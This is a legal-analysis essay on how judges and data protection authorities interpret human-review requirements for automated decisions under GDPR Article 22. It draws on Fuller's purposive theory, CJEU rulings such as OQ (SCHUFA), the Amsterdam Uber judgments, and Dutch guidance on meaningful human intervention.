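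Fuller gives the example of an incomplete sentence: "All improvements must be promptly reported to ...". On its own, he says, "improvement" means almost nothing. The word refers to patients if the sentence ends with "the head nurse" and to buildings if it ends with "the Town Planning Authority", but "the Dean of the Graduate Division" hardly clarifies it. Fuller argues that readers settle the meaning by asking "What can this rule be for?", and that they need to know something about hospitals or schools to answer. The words also affect one another's meaning, because an improvement must be something a person can report, and what counts as a report depends on why anyone wants the information.

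The invented clause is similarly unfinished because the legislators did not write what the reviewer must do next. It could end in several ways.

| Possible ending | What "review" would then involve | Is a five-second click enough? |
|---|---|---|
| "... and shall correct any error in it" | Checking the recommendation against the applicant's documents | No, unless the error is visible on the screen |
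| "... and shall explain it to the person concerned" | Understanding the grounds for it | No, if the employee sees only a score |
| "... and shall confirm that it concerns the right person" | Comparing two names | Quite possibly |
| "... and shall sign it" | Accepting it in one's own name | Possibly, though it would be unfair to the employee |

However, Fuller chose a word that suits his argument. "Improvement" means little until a reader knows what is improving, whereas "review" already implies that somebody examines something. His example is good evidence that purpose affects how much examination the clause requires, but much weaker evidence that a judge must know the purpose to rule out a mindless click.

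### The purposive reading

A purposive judge looks for the purpose that the rule leaves unstated. The best evidence would be a purpose clause or a statement of reasons. Without either, the judge can consult drafting papers and ask what problem prompted the law. Suppose the only useful document is a committee report about a benefits office, where software mixed up people with similar names and stopped payments to 200 of them.

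The judge must then decide how broadly to describe the aim. If the aim was to prevent mistaken identity, an employee who compares two names in five seconds may be doing everything the legislators wanted. If it was to prevent harmful errors of any kind, the employee needs the file and a realistic chance of noticing what is wrong with it. If it was to protect people from automated systems, the judge could justify requiring training, workload limits, override power and much else that nobody in the legislature mentioned. The story of the 200 claimants is consistent with all three descriptions. The judge chooses among them before considering the word "review", and that choice largely decides the case.

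In the last step, the judge prefers the meaning that serves the aim. Under the middle description, "review" means an examination that could reveal an error, so the click does not count. So far this seems better than the textualist reading, because the judge can explain how much examination is enough and why.

Fuller favoured this approach but knew that it could go badly wrong. He imagined a judge interpreting a ban on selling absinthe that was meant to promote health. The judge believes absinthe is wholesome, and so reads the ban as an instruction to sell it. Similar reasoning is uncomfortably plausible for human review. In the earlier lending example, approving everything left fewer errors than overriding freely. A judge who was sure that the clause aimed at accuracy could conclude that the bank served that aim best by telling employees to approve everything.

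Fuller's safeguard is what he calls structure, the integrity a statute gets from its parts and its relation to other rules. A judge may be creative only within the limits of that structure. For example, a judge could not read a clause that requires a person to review recommendations as one that discourages reviewing. Fuller concedes that structure has its own penumbra of unclear cases, so the safeguard rules out absurd readings but doesn't resolve the difficult ones.

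Fuller also thought critics' deeper fear was that purposive reading could turn a duty to act into a duty to have the right attitude. A law against Sunday golf and a law that compels people to kneel and pray may both be meant to fill churches, but the compulsory prayer is a far greater affront. He cites the American statutory duty to bargain "in good faith" as an example of the problem. An enforcer who finds clicking inadequate will be tempted to require an attentive, open-minded employee. The affront is slight because a loan file does not involve anybody's conscience, but there is still a practical difficulty, since an inspector can check whether the employee opened the file but will struggle to find out whether they cared what was in it.

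The method does not settle a case when several aims fit the rule and lead to different results. Fuller's remark about the noisy car suggests that having several possible aims is harmless when they lead to the same result, because a judge need not choose between quiet and safety if either aim would exclude the car. The five-second click is nearly as easy, because it would not catch errors, take account of unusual circumstances, slow the bank down much or give anyone a fair basis for blaming the employee. The case is harder if the employee spends ten minutes reading everything in each file, but the bank allows changes only where the software has identified the wrong person. That review would satisfy a legislature worried about mistaken identity or haste, but not one worried about unjust refusals. The evidence does not favour either reading, so a judge who chooses between them is making policy.

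### The European version

The Court of Justice of the European Union described its method in *CILFIT* (1982), a case about when national courts must refer questions to it. Judges must compare the different language versions of an EU law, which are all equally authentic, and remember that EU law has its own terminology. They must also read every provision in context and in the light of EU law as a whole, its objectives and its state of evolution when they apply the provision. Taking account of how the law has evolved departs from textualism, which fixes a provision's meaning at enactment.

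If the invented clause were EU law, comparing its language versions could help interpret it. A German text with *überprüfen* or a French one with *examiner* would make token review harder to defend, since the verbs mean roughly "check" and "examine".

The EU Court of Justice's purposive method is more constrained by wording than its reputation suggests. Lenaerts and Gutiérrez-Fons (2013), in *To Say What the Law of the EU Is*, write that the Court will never ignore clear and precise wording, whatever the provision's purpose. Lenaerts was the Court's vice-president at the time, so the account may be flattering. When a provision is open to several readings, the Court prefers one that keeps it effective, within the limits of the wording. Petrić, a legal scholar at the University of Zagreb, argues that it is misleading to call the Court "teleological", meaning guided by purposes, and that "contextualist"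 would be better. The Court used recitals and objectives in this way in *OQ*, the credit-scoring case.

The Court also uses drafting history, though cautiously. In a 1997 case about mineral water, the judges refused to require "properties favourable to health" because the Commission's proposal had referred to them and the Council's final text did not. By the same logic, if the Commission had proposed "a trained natural person" and the legislators had deleted "trained", the Court would be unlikely to put it back. Statements that negotiators made during drafting have no legal significance unless the text reflects them. The caution is justified because, as one of the advocates general who advise the Court pointed out in 1976, members of the Council may agree on a text without agreeing on what it means.

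The Court can't decline to answer just because a provision is unclear. Lenaerts and Gutiérrez-Fons write that doing so would be a denial of justice. They add that when a law has several equally important aims that conflict, the Court uses the principle of proportionality to decide which should prevail. This works only if the judges can identify the aims by other means.

The *Sturgeon* judgment of 2009 shows how far the Court will go to fill a gap. An EU regulation compensated passengers whose flights were cancelled but did not expressly compensate those whose flights were delayed. The judges reasoned that both groups lose time and that the law must treat comparable people equally. Passengers rerouted after a late cancellation could claim if they lost three hours or more, so the judges applied the same limit to delays. Advocate General Sharpston had agreed that excluding delayed passengers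 altogether violated equal treatment, but she thought the legislature should choose any "magic figure". The judges answered that a recital already linked "long delay" to compensation. Airlines and the British government asked the Court to reconsider in 2012, but it upheld the ruling.

A European judge could therefore hold that five seconds was not a "review", to keep the clause effective. To require three minutes, the judge would want a figure from elsewhere in the same law, as the *Sturgeon* judges had, but the invented clause comes with no such figure.

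### Deals, notice and loopholes

By 2006, textualists and purposivists had moved closer together. Textualists accepted that words have meaning only in context, and purposivists had adopted a "reasonable person" of their own to make the search for purpose more objective. In *What Divides Textualists from Purposivists?*, Manning (2006), a textualist, concluded that they still disagree about which context comes first. Textualists give priority to semantic context, meaning evidence of how a reasonable person uses words, while purposivists give priority to policy context, meaning evidence of how a reasonable person solves problems. For the invented clause, semantic evidence would include what bank staff mean when they say they have "reviewed" a file, and policy evidence would include research on how long people need to spot a bad recommendation.

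Manning defends the textualist priority by pointing to how legislators make deals. Suppose consumer groups wanted trained reviewers who could overrule the software, lenders wanted no reviewers, and "a natural person shall review" was the wording that could win a vote. A judge who added a training requirement to make this awkward compromise more coherent would give the consumer groups something they had failed to win. Manning argues that legislators can limit a deal only through detailed wording, so judges who disregard the details make reliable compromises much harder to reach.

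This argument is convincing if the legislators made a deal. But a judge reading an unexplained clause often can't tell whether they fought over training or didn't think of it. Drafting papers might show which, as they did with mineral water, and a textualist who refuses to consult them can only presume that a deal existed. The argument also helps lenders less than they might hope, because "review" was part of the bargain too, and a judge who accepts a click as review deprives the consumer groups of the one thing they obtained.

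Textualists also rely on notice. People need to know what a law requires before the authorities punish them, and they can read the text but not the legislators' minds. EU judges accept a version of this argument in criminal cases. According to Lenaerts and Gutiérrez-Fons, these judges will not depart from the wording in a way that creates or aggravates liability. But the argument assumes that ordinary readers interpret words without considering their purpose. Tobia, Slocum and Nourse tested such assumptions in *Statutory Interpretation From the Outside* (2022) by giving 4,500 people in the United States, and a sample of law students, hypothetical scenarios designed to trigger particular canons. In *Progressive Textualism* (2022), the same scholars accuse current textualists of inventing an "ordinary person" to suit their policy goals. They argue that real people consider a law's apparent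 purpose when they interpret it, and often give ambiguous legal terms a legal meaning.

If they are right, a bank can't claim surprise when a regulator says that clicking without looking is not review. It could still be surprised by a three-minute minimum, which nobody would guess from the text or from any obvious purpose. The notice argument is therefore a strong objection to adding detailed requirements to the clause, but a weak defence of token review.

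Purposivists argue from effectiveness. Nobody would enact a duty that a bank can meet by paying someone to click, they say, and a narrower reading of "review" gives the bank more to gain from designing its process around it. Textualists can reply that "effective" means nothing until somebody states the effect, which the clause doesn't do. They can also reply that legislators can close loopholes themselves, but amendments take years, and applicants suffer the consequences in the meantime. The first reply is better, but it doesn't show that a click is enough. A judge needs no precise purpose to see that a review without any examination would be pointless, and Scalia and Garner's own presumption allows the judge to take that into account.

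### Experiments on letter and spirit

Hart and Fuller both relied on their own intuitions. Struchiner, Hannikainen and de Almeida (2020) asked other people for theirs in *An experimental guide to vehicles in the park*. They first gave 272 volunteers a scenario in which a restaurant owner bans dogs to stop customers being bothered. Ninety per cent thought that somebody with a quiet dog, small and still enough to pass for a toy, had broken the rule. Only 27% thought so of somebody with a robot dog, although participants rated the robot much more of a nuisance.

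Their next study separated text from purpose more carefully. Two hundred volunteers, about half with some legal training, judged cases under four rules, including a ban on shoes in a house whose owner wants clean floors. Some visitors violated both the rule's text and its purpose (dirty boots), some only the text (brand-new shoes), some only the purpose (muddy bare feet) and some neither.

| What the person broke | Share who saw a breach of the rule |
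|---|---|
| Text and purpose | 93% |
| Text only | 62% |
| Purpose only | 22% |
| Neither | 4% |

Participants with legal training gave similar answers: 58% saw a breach when only the text was broken and 25% when only the purpose was. Purpose mattered to people, but the text mattered more. The pattern failed in one scenario, the vehicle in the park, which used a toy car that most people apparently decided was not a vehicle.

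Token review could belong in either of two rows of that table. If a click counts as a "review", the bank has violated only the rule's purpose, and the relevant figure is 22%. If it does not, the bank has violated both the text and the purpose, and the figure is 93%. These percentages come from examples involving shoes and mobile phones and would not transfer exactly to a bank, but they suggest that a great deal depends on how "review" is interpreted.

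A third study is closer to the bank's situation because it was unclear whether the text covered the conduct. In one of its 24 scenarios, the legislature bans sending text messages while driving after a fatal accident has occurred, and a driver then crashes while dictating a message to his phone. Separate groups, totaling 175 volunteers, judged whether the person in each scenario had broken the rule, whether the text covered the conduct, and whether the person deserved blame. Judgments about rule-breaking correlated about equally with judgments about the text (0.55) and about blame (0.61), though these figures are rough because there were only 24 scenarios. They fit Hart's theory as well as Fuller's, since Hart also expected people to look beyond the words in unclear cases. In further tests, blame affected people's judgments when they answered spontaneously, and people kept closer to the text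 in conditions that encouraged analysis.

*Coordination and expertise foster legal textualism* (Hannikainen and colleagues, 2022) reports studies with 5,794 participants, including a survey experiment in 15 countries. People mostly relied on a rule's letter over its spirit, though the strength of this preference varied markedly between countries. Legal experts were more textualist than laypeople because they were readier to set aside their moral view of the act. In a separate game, two players who could not communicate kept closer to the literal meaning when they were rewarded for giving the same answer. The researchers suggest that literal meaning gives people with different values an obvious point of agreement. That would help a bank and a regulator anticipate each other where the literal meaning is obvious, but the literal meaning of "review" is not entirely obvious.

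These results are also limited as a guide to unexplained laws, because Struchiner and colleagues told participants the purpose of each rule, so nobody had to work out why the homeowner disliked shoes. Someone reading the invented clause would have to guess its purpose, and people who guess differently might disagree more than these participants did, or might fall back on the text.

*Traditional and Computational Canons* asked 2,373 lawyers and 4,533 non-lawyers how they would read the disputed words in 180 real cases. In each case, a judge had claimed to follow the text's plain meaning while preferring one canon to another. In a typical case, about three-quarters of participants agreed on one reading, and the court had chosen that reading in four cases out of five. Lawyers who were paid for accuracy predicted the majority's reading at a similar rate. A bank's lawyer could therefore forecast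 the ordinary understanding of "review" fairly well, but a judge who claimed to follow the plain meaning might still read the word differently.

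## European courts and the right not to face solely automated decisions

European judges have had to settle disputes about Article 22 of the GDPR, an oversight rule whose binding text doesn't state its purpose. Legislators took the article's undefined word "solely" from Article 15 of the 1995 Data Protection Directive, the EU's previous privacy law. The officials who drafted Article 15 recorded the concerns that led them to write it.

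### What the drafters feared

Bygrave (2000), in *Minding the machine*, traces the idea of a right not to face solely automated decisions to a French statute of 1978, which was stricter for judges than for everybody else. Judges could not base a decision that appraised human conduct on any automatic processing that described the person's profile or personality. Government bodies and companies could not base such a decision "solely" on that processing. French legislators therefore knew how to write a complete ban, but chose to let officials and companies use the machine's output if something else also contributed to the decision.

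The European Commission proposed an EU version of this right in 1990 and rewrote it in 1992, giving a different reason each time. In 1990 it wanted people to be able to take part in important decisions about themselves. It feared that powerful institutions would look only at a person's "data shadow", leaving the person with no influence. In 1992 it was more worried that human decision-makers might give too much weight to software's results, which look objective and beyond dispute, and abdicate their responsibility. Researchers now call this tendency to rely too much on a machine's output automation bias.

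These worries call for different kinds of reviewers. An employee who reads every loan file but never speaks to the applicant may be very good at resisting the software's recommendation, but gives the applicant no influence over the decision. An employee who phones every applicant and then follows the score regardless listens to applicants but doesn't resist the recommendation.

The 1992 commentary is the best evidence of what the drafters thought about token review. As Bygrave quotes it, the Commission meant to prohibit "the strict application by the user" of the system's results. Software could assist, but human judgment was still required. An employer would break the rule by rejecting a job-seeker purely because of a computerised psychological test. A bank could let software approve loans, but after a bad score it had to protect the applicant's interests, for example by postponing its answer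 until it had done a "flesh-and-blood" study of the case. The Commission also thought the share of human judgment should be proportionate to the danger to the individual. By this standard, an employee who clicks "approve" on a refusal after five seconds is doing what the drafters wanted to prevent.

The operative text of Article 15 gave people a right not to be subject to significant decisions based "solely" on automated evaluation of them. It did not mention deference to machines or any scale of human judgment. National legislators could choose what kind of right it was. Norway let people object to such decisions, while Belgium banned them.

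The GDPR's legislators kept the word "solely" and added a right to human intervention, but the concerns they listed in recital 71 do not include employees trusting a score too much. That concern best explains why an employee's click to approve a score should not count as human involvement, yet it appears in neither the GDPR's articles nor its recitals. An enforcer has to look for it in papers about the 1995 Data Protection Directive, which the GDPR replaced.

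Those papers deserve some weight. EU judges usually disregard drafting statements that the text does not reflect, but here the Commission was explaining a word that the legislators adopted in 1995 and kept in the GDPR. The papers are a decent argument against accepting token review, but they do not help decide whether two minutes of review would be enough.

Bygrave also considered how literally to read "solely". Because people write the programs, a very strict reading would mean that no decision is wholly automated and the article has no effect. He concluded that the word must be relative and covers cases where nobody actively exercises "any real influence" on the outcome. His example is a decision that an organisation attributes to a person although nobody actively assessed the computer's result before it became final.

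A person can assess a case without influencing its outcome. An employee might study 50 files carefully and agree with the software every time, leaving every outcome the same as it would have been without the assessment. Assessment seems the better test, because an enforcer can look for evidence of it in a single case, while influence shows only when the human disagrees.

### How the Court read "decision"

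The CJEU first interpreted Article 22 in *OQ*, which lawyers often call the *SCHUFA* judgment after the company whose credit scores were at issue. The court began in paragraph 41 with its usual method of considering wording, context and purpose. In paragraph 43 it identified three conditions for the article to apply. Somebody must have made a decision, automated processing must be its only basis, and its effects on the person must be legal or similarly significant.

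In paragraphs 44 to 50, the CJEU rejected SCHUFA's defence that its clients made the decisions. The GDPR does not define "decision", but Article 22 covers acts that significantly affect someone as well as acts with legal effects, and according to recital 71 a decision "may include a measure". The judges concluded that the concept was broad enough to include calculating a credit score. They relied on the Wiesbaden court's finding that banks almost always refused the loan when the score was too low. Since the score played "a determining role", the CJEU held that calculating it was itself the decision.

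The argument from wording shows only that "decision" can include a score. In ordinary speech, SCHUFA's score was a prediction and the decision was the bank's, so a textualist might well have concluded that the score fell outside the rule.

The judges considered the law's purpose in paragraphs 57 to 59. They had already noted that the GDPR allows solely automated decisions on only a few grounds and attaches extra duties to them, including a duty to give the person "meaningful information about the logic involved". From this they inferred that the legislators thought such decisions carried particular risks, and they used recital 71 to identify those risks. This is close to what Fuller recommended, because the judges found the purpose in the law's structure as well as its preamble.

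Paragraphs 61 to 63 contain the most persuasive reasoning. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision and the score were mere preparation, OQ could not demand an explanation of the logic from SCHUFA, because SCHUFA would not have decided anything. She could ask the bank, but the bank generally does not know how SCHUFA calculated the score, so neither company would have to tell her anything useful. The judges called this a gap in legal protection and saw a risk that companies would circumvent Article 22.

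The ruling rested mainly on purpose, although in paragraph 51 the judges presented context and purpose as merely corroborating the wording. The wording allowed both readings, and the gap was the best reason for preferring one of them.

### The question the Court avoided

The judges dealt with "solely" in a single paragraph (47). Nobody disputed that SCHUFA's scoring was profiling, and the Wiesbaden court's question described the calculation as automated, so they treated the condition as met. Profiling alone doesn't make a decision solely automated. The GDPR defines it as automated processing that evaluates a person, and somebody can still assess a profile before anyone acts on it. But the judges had already held that SCHUFA's score was itself the decision, so they didn't need to examine what the bank's staff did with it.

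The judges therefore did not say whether a click by the bank's employee is enough, or whether the law requires a minute's reading or a full reassessment by someone with authority to lend. They considered the bank's behaviour only to decide whether it "draws strongly" on the score, not whether anyone reviewed the score properly.

Suppose three banks buy scores from the same agency, and each receives 1,000 applications from people with low scores.

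| Bank | What employees do | Loans refused |
|---|---|---|
| A | Click after five seconds | 980 |
| B | Read each file for ten minutes and form their own view | 980 |
| C | Treat the score as one factor among several | 600 |

Banks A and B both refuse almost everybody with a low score. If the test is the pattern of outcomes, the agency's score is an automated decision in both cases, regardless of Bank B's effort. If the test is the score's actual influence, somebody must work out what Bank B would have decided without it. The judges did not have to choose between these tests because neither side had presented an example like Bank B.

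Another difficulty arises if the agency sends the same score for the same person to Banks A and C. The score would probably be a decision under Article 22 when sent to Bank A, but not when sent to Bank C. Whether the agency broke the law would then depend on how its customers behave, which is awkward for a provision that the Court describes as a prohibition in principle.

In *Rechtsbescherming tegen risicoprofilering* ("Legal protection against risk profiling"), Çapkurt (2025) identifies a practical problem with this test. Whether a score counts as a decision depends on its effect on whoever receives it, so nobody can apply the test until the organisation explains how it uses the score. In *OQ* the judges knew that a low score nearly always led to refusal. Where an organisation is less open, Çapkurt expects affected people and judges to find it very hard to establish a breach. An organisation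 could benefit from keeping no record of what its reviewers do, unless the court makes it prove that their review was real.

Dutch officials soon disagreed about what the judgment meant. According to Çapkurt, the law firm that advises the Dutch state concluded in March 2024 that using a risk profile to select someone for extra checks was probably a solely automated decision. This alarmed ministers because no Dutch statute authorised this kind of profiling. In October the Dutch data protection authority advised that public bodies could use such profiles without specific legislation if they met five conditions, including meaningful human intervention before any consequences followed. Çapkurt doubts that this advice fits Article 22. The dispute is understandable because the Court had declared a score to be a decision without explaining what kind of later human review, if any, would change that.

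The ruling also extended the right to human intervention to the scoring stage. SCHUFA may calculate scores of this kind only under one of Article 22's exceptions, such as a national law with suitable safeguards. In paragraph 66 the judges required those safeguards to include a right to human intervention by the "controller", the organisation responsible for the processing, which for the score is SCHUFA. They did not explain what a SCHUFA employee should do when OQ asks for this intervention. The employee might check the data, hear her side or recalculate the score by hand, and each would serve a different purpose.

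An enforcer should also be careful about applying *OQ* to a bank that runs its own software. The judges tied their argument about circumvention to a case with three parties, where the company that had the information was not the one refusing the loan. A bank with its own system already has the information. The argument can still be extended to it, because a bank that escapes Article 22 with a click also escapes the duties that come with it. That extension seems right, but a bank's lawyers would have a respectable case against it.

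### Passenger records and a duty to review

Eighteen months before it decided *OQ*, the Court of Justice of the European Union considered a law that expressly required human review. The case, *Ligue des droits humains* (2022), concerned the EU directive on passenger name records, which contain the information that airlines collect when people book flights. A passenger information unit in each member state compares these records with databases and preset criteria to find people who may be involved in terrorism or serious crime. When the software finds a match, the unit must review it individually "by non-automated means" to verify whether the police or another authority needs to act.

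Read literally, that duty requires little more than a check by a person, but the judges read much more into it. The staff must look for false positives, meaning innocent people whom the software has flagged, and for discriminatory results. They may pass on a match only if their review supports a reasonable suspicion and they have no reason to believe that the processing led to discriminatory results. Governments must give the unit enough staff and resources, set clear rules for the reviewers, and ensure that the unit sets objective criteria for the review. The unit must document each review so that others can check whether it was lawful. An authority deciding what to do about the passenger must take the result of the human review into account and, where applicable, prefer it to the software's.

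The judges started from the words "individual" and "non-automated", but they justified these requirements almost entirely by what they had decided the reviewer was for. They observed in paragraph 178 that the software has a "fairly substantial margin of error", since it works with unverified data and preset criteria. A reviewer who has to find mistakes needs some way to recognise them, so the unit must have criteria. The reviewer must also look for discrimination, because the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights prohibits it.

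The judges relied more on the text when they considered artificial intelligence. The directive requires the criteria to be "pre-determined", and in paragraph 194 they held that this rules out self-learning systems that can change their own criteria or weightings without human intervention or review. They also reasoned from purpose. If nobody can tell why a program flagged a passenger, the individual review may become redundant, and the passenger may be unable to challenge the result in court. That second reason would also count against a bank whose employee sees an unexplained score, although Article 22 has no word like "pre-determined" to support a similar ban.

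If judges read Article 22 this way, the bank would need to give its employee written criteria for recognising a wrongful refusal, keep records of each review, and let the employee's conclusion prevail. The five-second click would fail, but a thoughtful two-minute review might pass, because the judges set no minimum time and left governments to write the detailed rules.

There are two reasons to hesitate before applying the ruling to private lending. First, the passenger directive imposes a duty to review, so the judges could hardly avoid explaining what a review involves, whereas Article 22 mainly describes decisions made without human involvement. Second, the judges were testing whether a system that collects data on every passenger flying into or out of the EU was compatible with fundamental rights, and a demanding interpretation of the directive helped keep it within what was strictly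 necessary. Judges considering a lender's software are not under the same pressure to add safeguards.

Some lawyers thought the judges had gone far, perhaps too far. The commentary *A Directive altered beyond recognition* points out that they also cut the period for keeping ordinary passengers' data from five years to six months and seem to have introduced a duty to notify people after a match. The complaint fairly describes the result. On human review, though, the judges were more restrained than the title suggests, because they required governments and units to produce criteria rather than writing them themselves.

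### Explanation and the power to contest

The Court returned to credit scoring in February 2025, in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract costing about €10 a month because an automated credit check suggested that the customer might not pay. The customer wanted to know how the credit agency had reached that result.

The judges read the GDPR's right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" as requiring an explanation of the procedure and principles that the agency had actually applied to the customer's data, although the phrase could also mean a general description of the software. The agency might meet this requirement by telling the customer how different data would have changed the result, but not by handing over a complicated formula. If the agency believes that an answer would reveal trade secrets, it must give the disputed information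 to the authority or court, which weighs both sides' interests.

The judges again relied mainly on purpose, reasoning that nobody can effectively contest a decision without understanding it. This is the clearest sign so far of the purpose the Court attaches to the safeguards in Article 22(3). The person who intervenes at the applicant's request is there at least partly to hear the applicant's challenge to the decision.

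Bygrave had pointed out 25 years earlier that if people have a right to know the logic behind a decision, the organisations making it must understand that logic and keep documents that explain it. The bank's employee, who sees the word "Refuse" and a number, could not explain the refusal to anyone.

In November 2025, seven years after OQ's complaint, the Wiesbaden court held that SCHUFA owed her a fuller explanation of her score. The court could require this because the CJEU had classified the score as a decision. SCHUFA's original answer, a score and a rough outline of the method, might have been enough under the narrower reading of "decision" that the company wanted.

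### Symbolic review in Amsterdam

Dutch judges had to decide the question that the CJEU avoided, because Uber claimed that its employees had reviewed the software's output. London drivers, supported by the App Drivers & Couriers Union, brought cases against Uber and its competitor Ola. On 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal gave three judgments, one of them on four drivers whose accounts Uber had closed for alleged fraud.

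Uber's fraud software applied dozens of rules to look for suspicious behaviour. According to *Uber judgment*, an account of the case by the law firm BDK Advokati, Uber told the court that two members of its risk team then made the final decision. Company protocols required them to consider other facts as well as the software's findings. This was a strong defence on a literal reading of "solely", since two people took part in every decision.

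The judges rejected Uber's argument about human involvement for three of the four drivers. According to *April 2023* by WageIndicator, an organisation that collects information about work and pay, they found that Uber had not shown that the work of its team in Kraków was "much more than a purely symbolic act". Uber had not spoken to these drivers, and it gave the court no examples or figures for cases in which staff contacted a driver after an initial block and used the conversation to decide whether to close the account. Fountain Court, a set of barristers' chambers in London, notes that the appeal judges overturned the lower court on this point.

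The fourth driver lost. Nobody disputed that Uber had interviewed the driver before closing the account, and the judges thought the interview made it sufficiently plausible that a human had really intervened.

The ruling depended on purpose, because a judge can disregard two employees who achieve nothing only by asking what their involvement is for. But the judges said little about that purpose. They took a test from the European data protection authorities' guidelines, under which human involvement must be more than symbolic, and then decided the case on the evidence. Uber had described a procedure but had not shown what its staff did with these drivers' files.

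This approach solves part of the problem that Çapkurt describes. The organisation knows how its reviewers work and the affected person usually doesn't, so it makes sense for the organisation to produce the evidence. The bank in the earlier example would need records of what the employee read and perhaps examples of employees departing from the software's recommendation. A policy telling employees to review each recommendation would not be enough.

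The interview is good evidence of human involvement if the rule's purpose is to let people influence decisions about them, as the Commission wanted in 1990, but weaker evidence if the purpose is to stop staff from deferring to software, the Commission's worry in 1992. An employee can listen to a driver and still do what the software suggested. A team that spent an hour checking the driver's trips without phoning the driver might correct more errors. The judges did not rule out other kinds of evidence, so an organisation should not assume that a phone call is always necessary or always enough.

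The same judges read another part of the GDPR much more literally. The drivers wanted to know how the software worked, and the judges had to decide whether the right to information about its logic covers partly automated decisions. The Dutch case note *Leg het me nog één keer uit* ("Explain it to me one more time") (Metikoš, 2023) describes how the judges compared language versions of the GDPR. They accepted that the Dutch text could cover partly automated decisions, but thought the English and French texts pointed to a right limited to solely automated ones.

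Metikoš finds the judges' view understandable but is not convinced by it. The English text provides for information "at least in those cases", and he argues that these words can refer to automated decision-making in general. He calls the provision a hard case in Hart's sense and prefers a broader reading because software can play a crucial part in a decision that a human formally makes.

The narrow reading gives the organisation more to gain from token review. If the bank persuades a court that the click is human involvement, the applicant loses the protection of Article 22 and the right to learn how the software reached its recommendation. The applicant needs that information to show that the employee added nothing. A purposive judge would have had good reason to avoid this result. Oddly, the Amsterdam judges accepted it on the same day that they held that symbolic review was not enough.

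Where the right did apply, the judges interpreted it generously. Metikoš reports that they required information about the factors in the decision and their weights at an aggregated level, complete enough for the driver to understand the reasons. They also held that trade secrets did not justify withholding everything. Uber was slow to comply, and a Dutch court imposed a penalty of €584,000 in October 2023, according to Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights*.

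Across the Uber and Ola judgments, the Amsterdam court also treated ride allocation, price calculation, driver ratings and fraud scores as automated decisions. Its ruling on fraud scores came eight months before the CJEU held that a credit score could be a decision.

Cases are simpler when nobody claims that a human took part. The Dutch authority's 2026 fine on Uber, nearly €825 million according to CNIL's *Automated decisions*, concerned account deactivations without any human intervention. A foundation alleges in a collective claim, *Stichting WIE International v Uber BV en Uber Technologies Inc*, that Uber also sets drivers' pay and allocates rides without human intervention. If the allegation is true, those decisions are "solely" automated on any reading of the word, and the parties will have to argue about other issues, such as whether the effects are significant or an exception applies.

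### The Austrian employment service

Austrian courts considered a system in which the human had a clearer role. The public employment service (AMS) developed software to estimate each job-seeker's chances of finding work and sort them into a high, medium or low group. An adviser would see the result and make the final choice of group, which could affect the help the person received.

The Austrian data protection authority prohibited the system in August 2020. The Federal Administrative Court overturned the prohibition that December. On Article 22, the court reasoned that the decision was not solely automated because advisers had the final say. This was a natural reading of the text, and it resembles SCHUFA's argument about the banks.

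The Supreme Administrative Court set that judgment aside in December 2023, two weeks after *OQ*. It followed the CJEU's purposive reasoning over the more literal reading and held that the software's estimate could itself be an automated decision if it largely determined what the adviser did. It sent the case back because the lower court had not established how far advisers would actually follow the estimates.

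## European data protection authorities: guidance and fines

Courts rule on Article 22 only occasionally, so organisations mostly rely on data protection authorities for the meaning of "solely". These authorities treat a decision as solely automated unless the human involvement in it was "meaningful", a word that does not appear in the article.

### How "meaningful" became the test

The word comes from the *Guidelines on Automated individual decision-making and Profiling*, which a committee of national data protection authorities wrote in 2017 and revised in February 2018. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which replaced the committee and coordinates the authorities' work, endorsed the guidelines when the GDPR took effect that May.

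The regulators defined solely automated decision-making as deciding by technological means "without human involvement". Read literally, that would exclude a decision by the bank's employee, who clicks "approve" after five seconds. But the regulators added that an organisation cannot avoid Article 22 by "fabricating human involvement", and that oversight must be more than "a token gesture". The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. If staff routinely apply the software's profiles without actually influencing the result, the decision is still solely automated.

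This is a sensible reading of "solely". A decision rests only on software if nothing else contributed to it, and an employee who just passes on the result contributes nothing. The argument doesn't depend on any theory of why a human should be involved, but it gets weaker once the employee contributes even a little. Someone who opens the file for twenty seconds and checks the applicant's income has contributed something. Whether that contribution is "meaningful" depends on what it was supposed to achieve, which the guidelines do little to clarify.

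"Actual influence" has the same weakness as Bygrave's "real influence", because a conscientious employee who always agrees with the software changes no outcome and so would fail the test. The regulators presumably did not intend this, since they also asked reviewers to consider the data, but they did not explain how the two requirements fit together.

### The Dutch authority fills in the details

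The Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, has tried to turn the test into practical advice. In March 2025 it consulted on a draft, *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), and that July it published the final guidance. In the draft it admitted that nobody had yet fully defined what makes human intervention meaningful. Both versions cover the subject under four headings: people, technology and design, process, and governance.

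The advice on people is mostly about facts that software misses. In one of the draft's examples, an algorithm marks a warehouse worker as an underperformer for clocking in late, and a human reviewer notices that the worker had a dentist's appointment. In another, software treats an unusually large sum as a sign of fraud when somebody has misplaced a comma. An empty address field may also look suspicious, although the person may have a protected address for safety reasons. The authority wants reviewers to have the opportunity to consider such facts and, if necessary, contact the person. The bank's employee, who sees only the word "Refuse" and a score, has no such opportunity. Without it, the authority warns, the decision could still count as solely automated.

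The draft also explains well why people defer to numbers. A recruiter interviews a candidate and thinks they lack leadership, but software has given the candidate's cover letter a nine for leadership. The recruiter may doubt their own judgment because it is harder to explain than a score. An employer could make this worse by requiring written reasons only from recruiters who disagree with the software. Those reasons would be useful evidence for an inspector, but recruiters would soon learn that they could save time by agreeing with the software.

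Another example shows how an organisation can undermine a reviewer who looks independent. An intermediary that handles claims for insurers tells its reviewers that decisions should not favour the policyholder too often. The reviewers might have plenty of time, good training and formal power to overrule the software, but an inspector who checked only their job descriptions would miss their most important instruction.

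The authority's section on technology and design covers automation bias and its opposite, the tendency to distrust an algorithm even when it is right. It also covers how much data the screen shows, in what context and in what order. The order matters because an employee who reads "Refuse" before opening the file may then look for reasons to refuse. The process section covers timing, workload, authority and support, and the governance section covers implementation, training, testing and monitoring.

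Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention in automated decision making* lists override rates among the final guidance's monitoring measures. Override rates are useful for spotting possible problems. If reviewers approve 10,000 recommendations in a row, someone should find out why. But they are a poor test of whether review is adequate, because in the earlier lending example an expert reviewer and a careless one both changed 7.5% of recommendations.

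### Several purposes and no order of priority

The draft explains what human involvement protects by quoting Article 14(2) of the AI Act, under which oversight aims to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. It treats this provision as clarifying what human involvement means under the GDPR.

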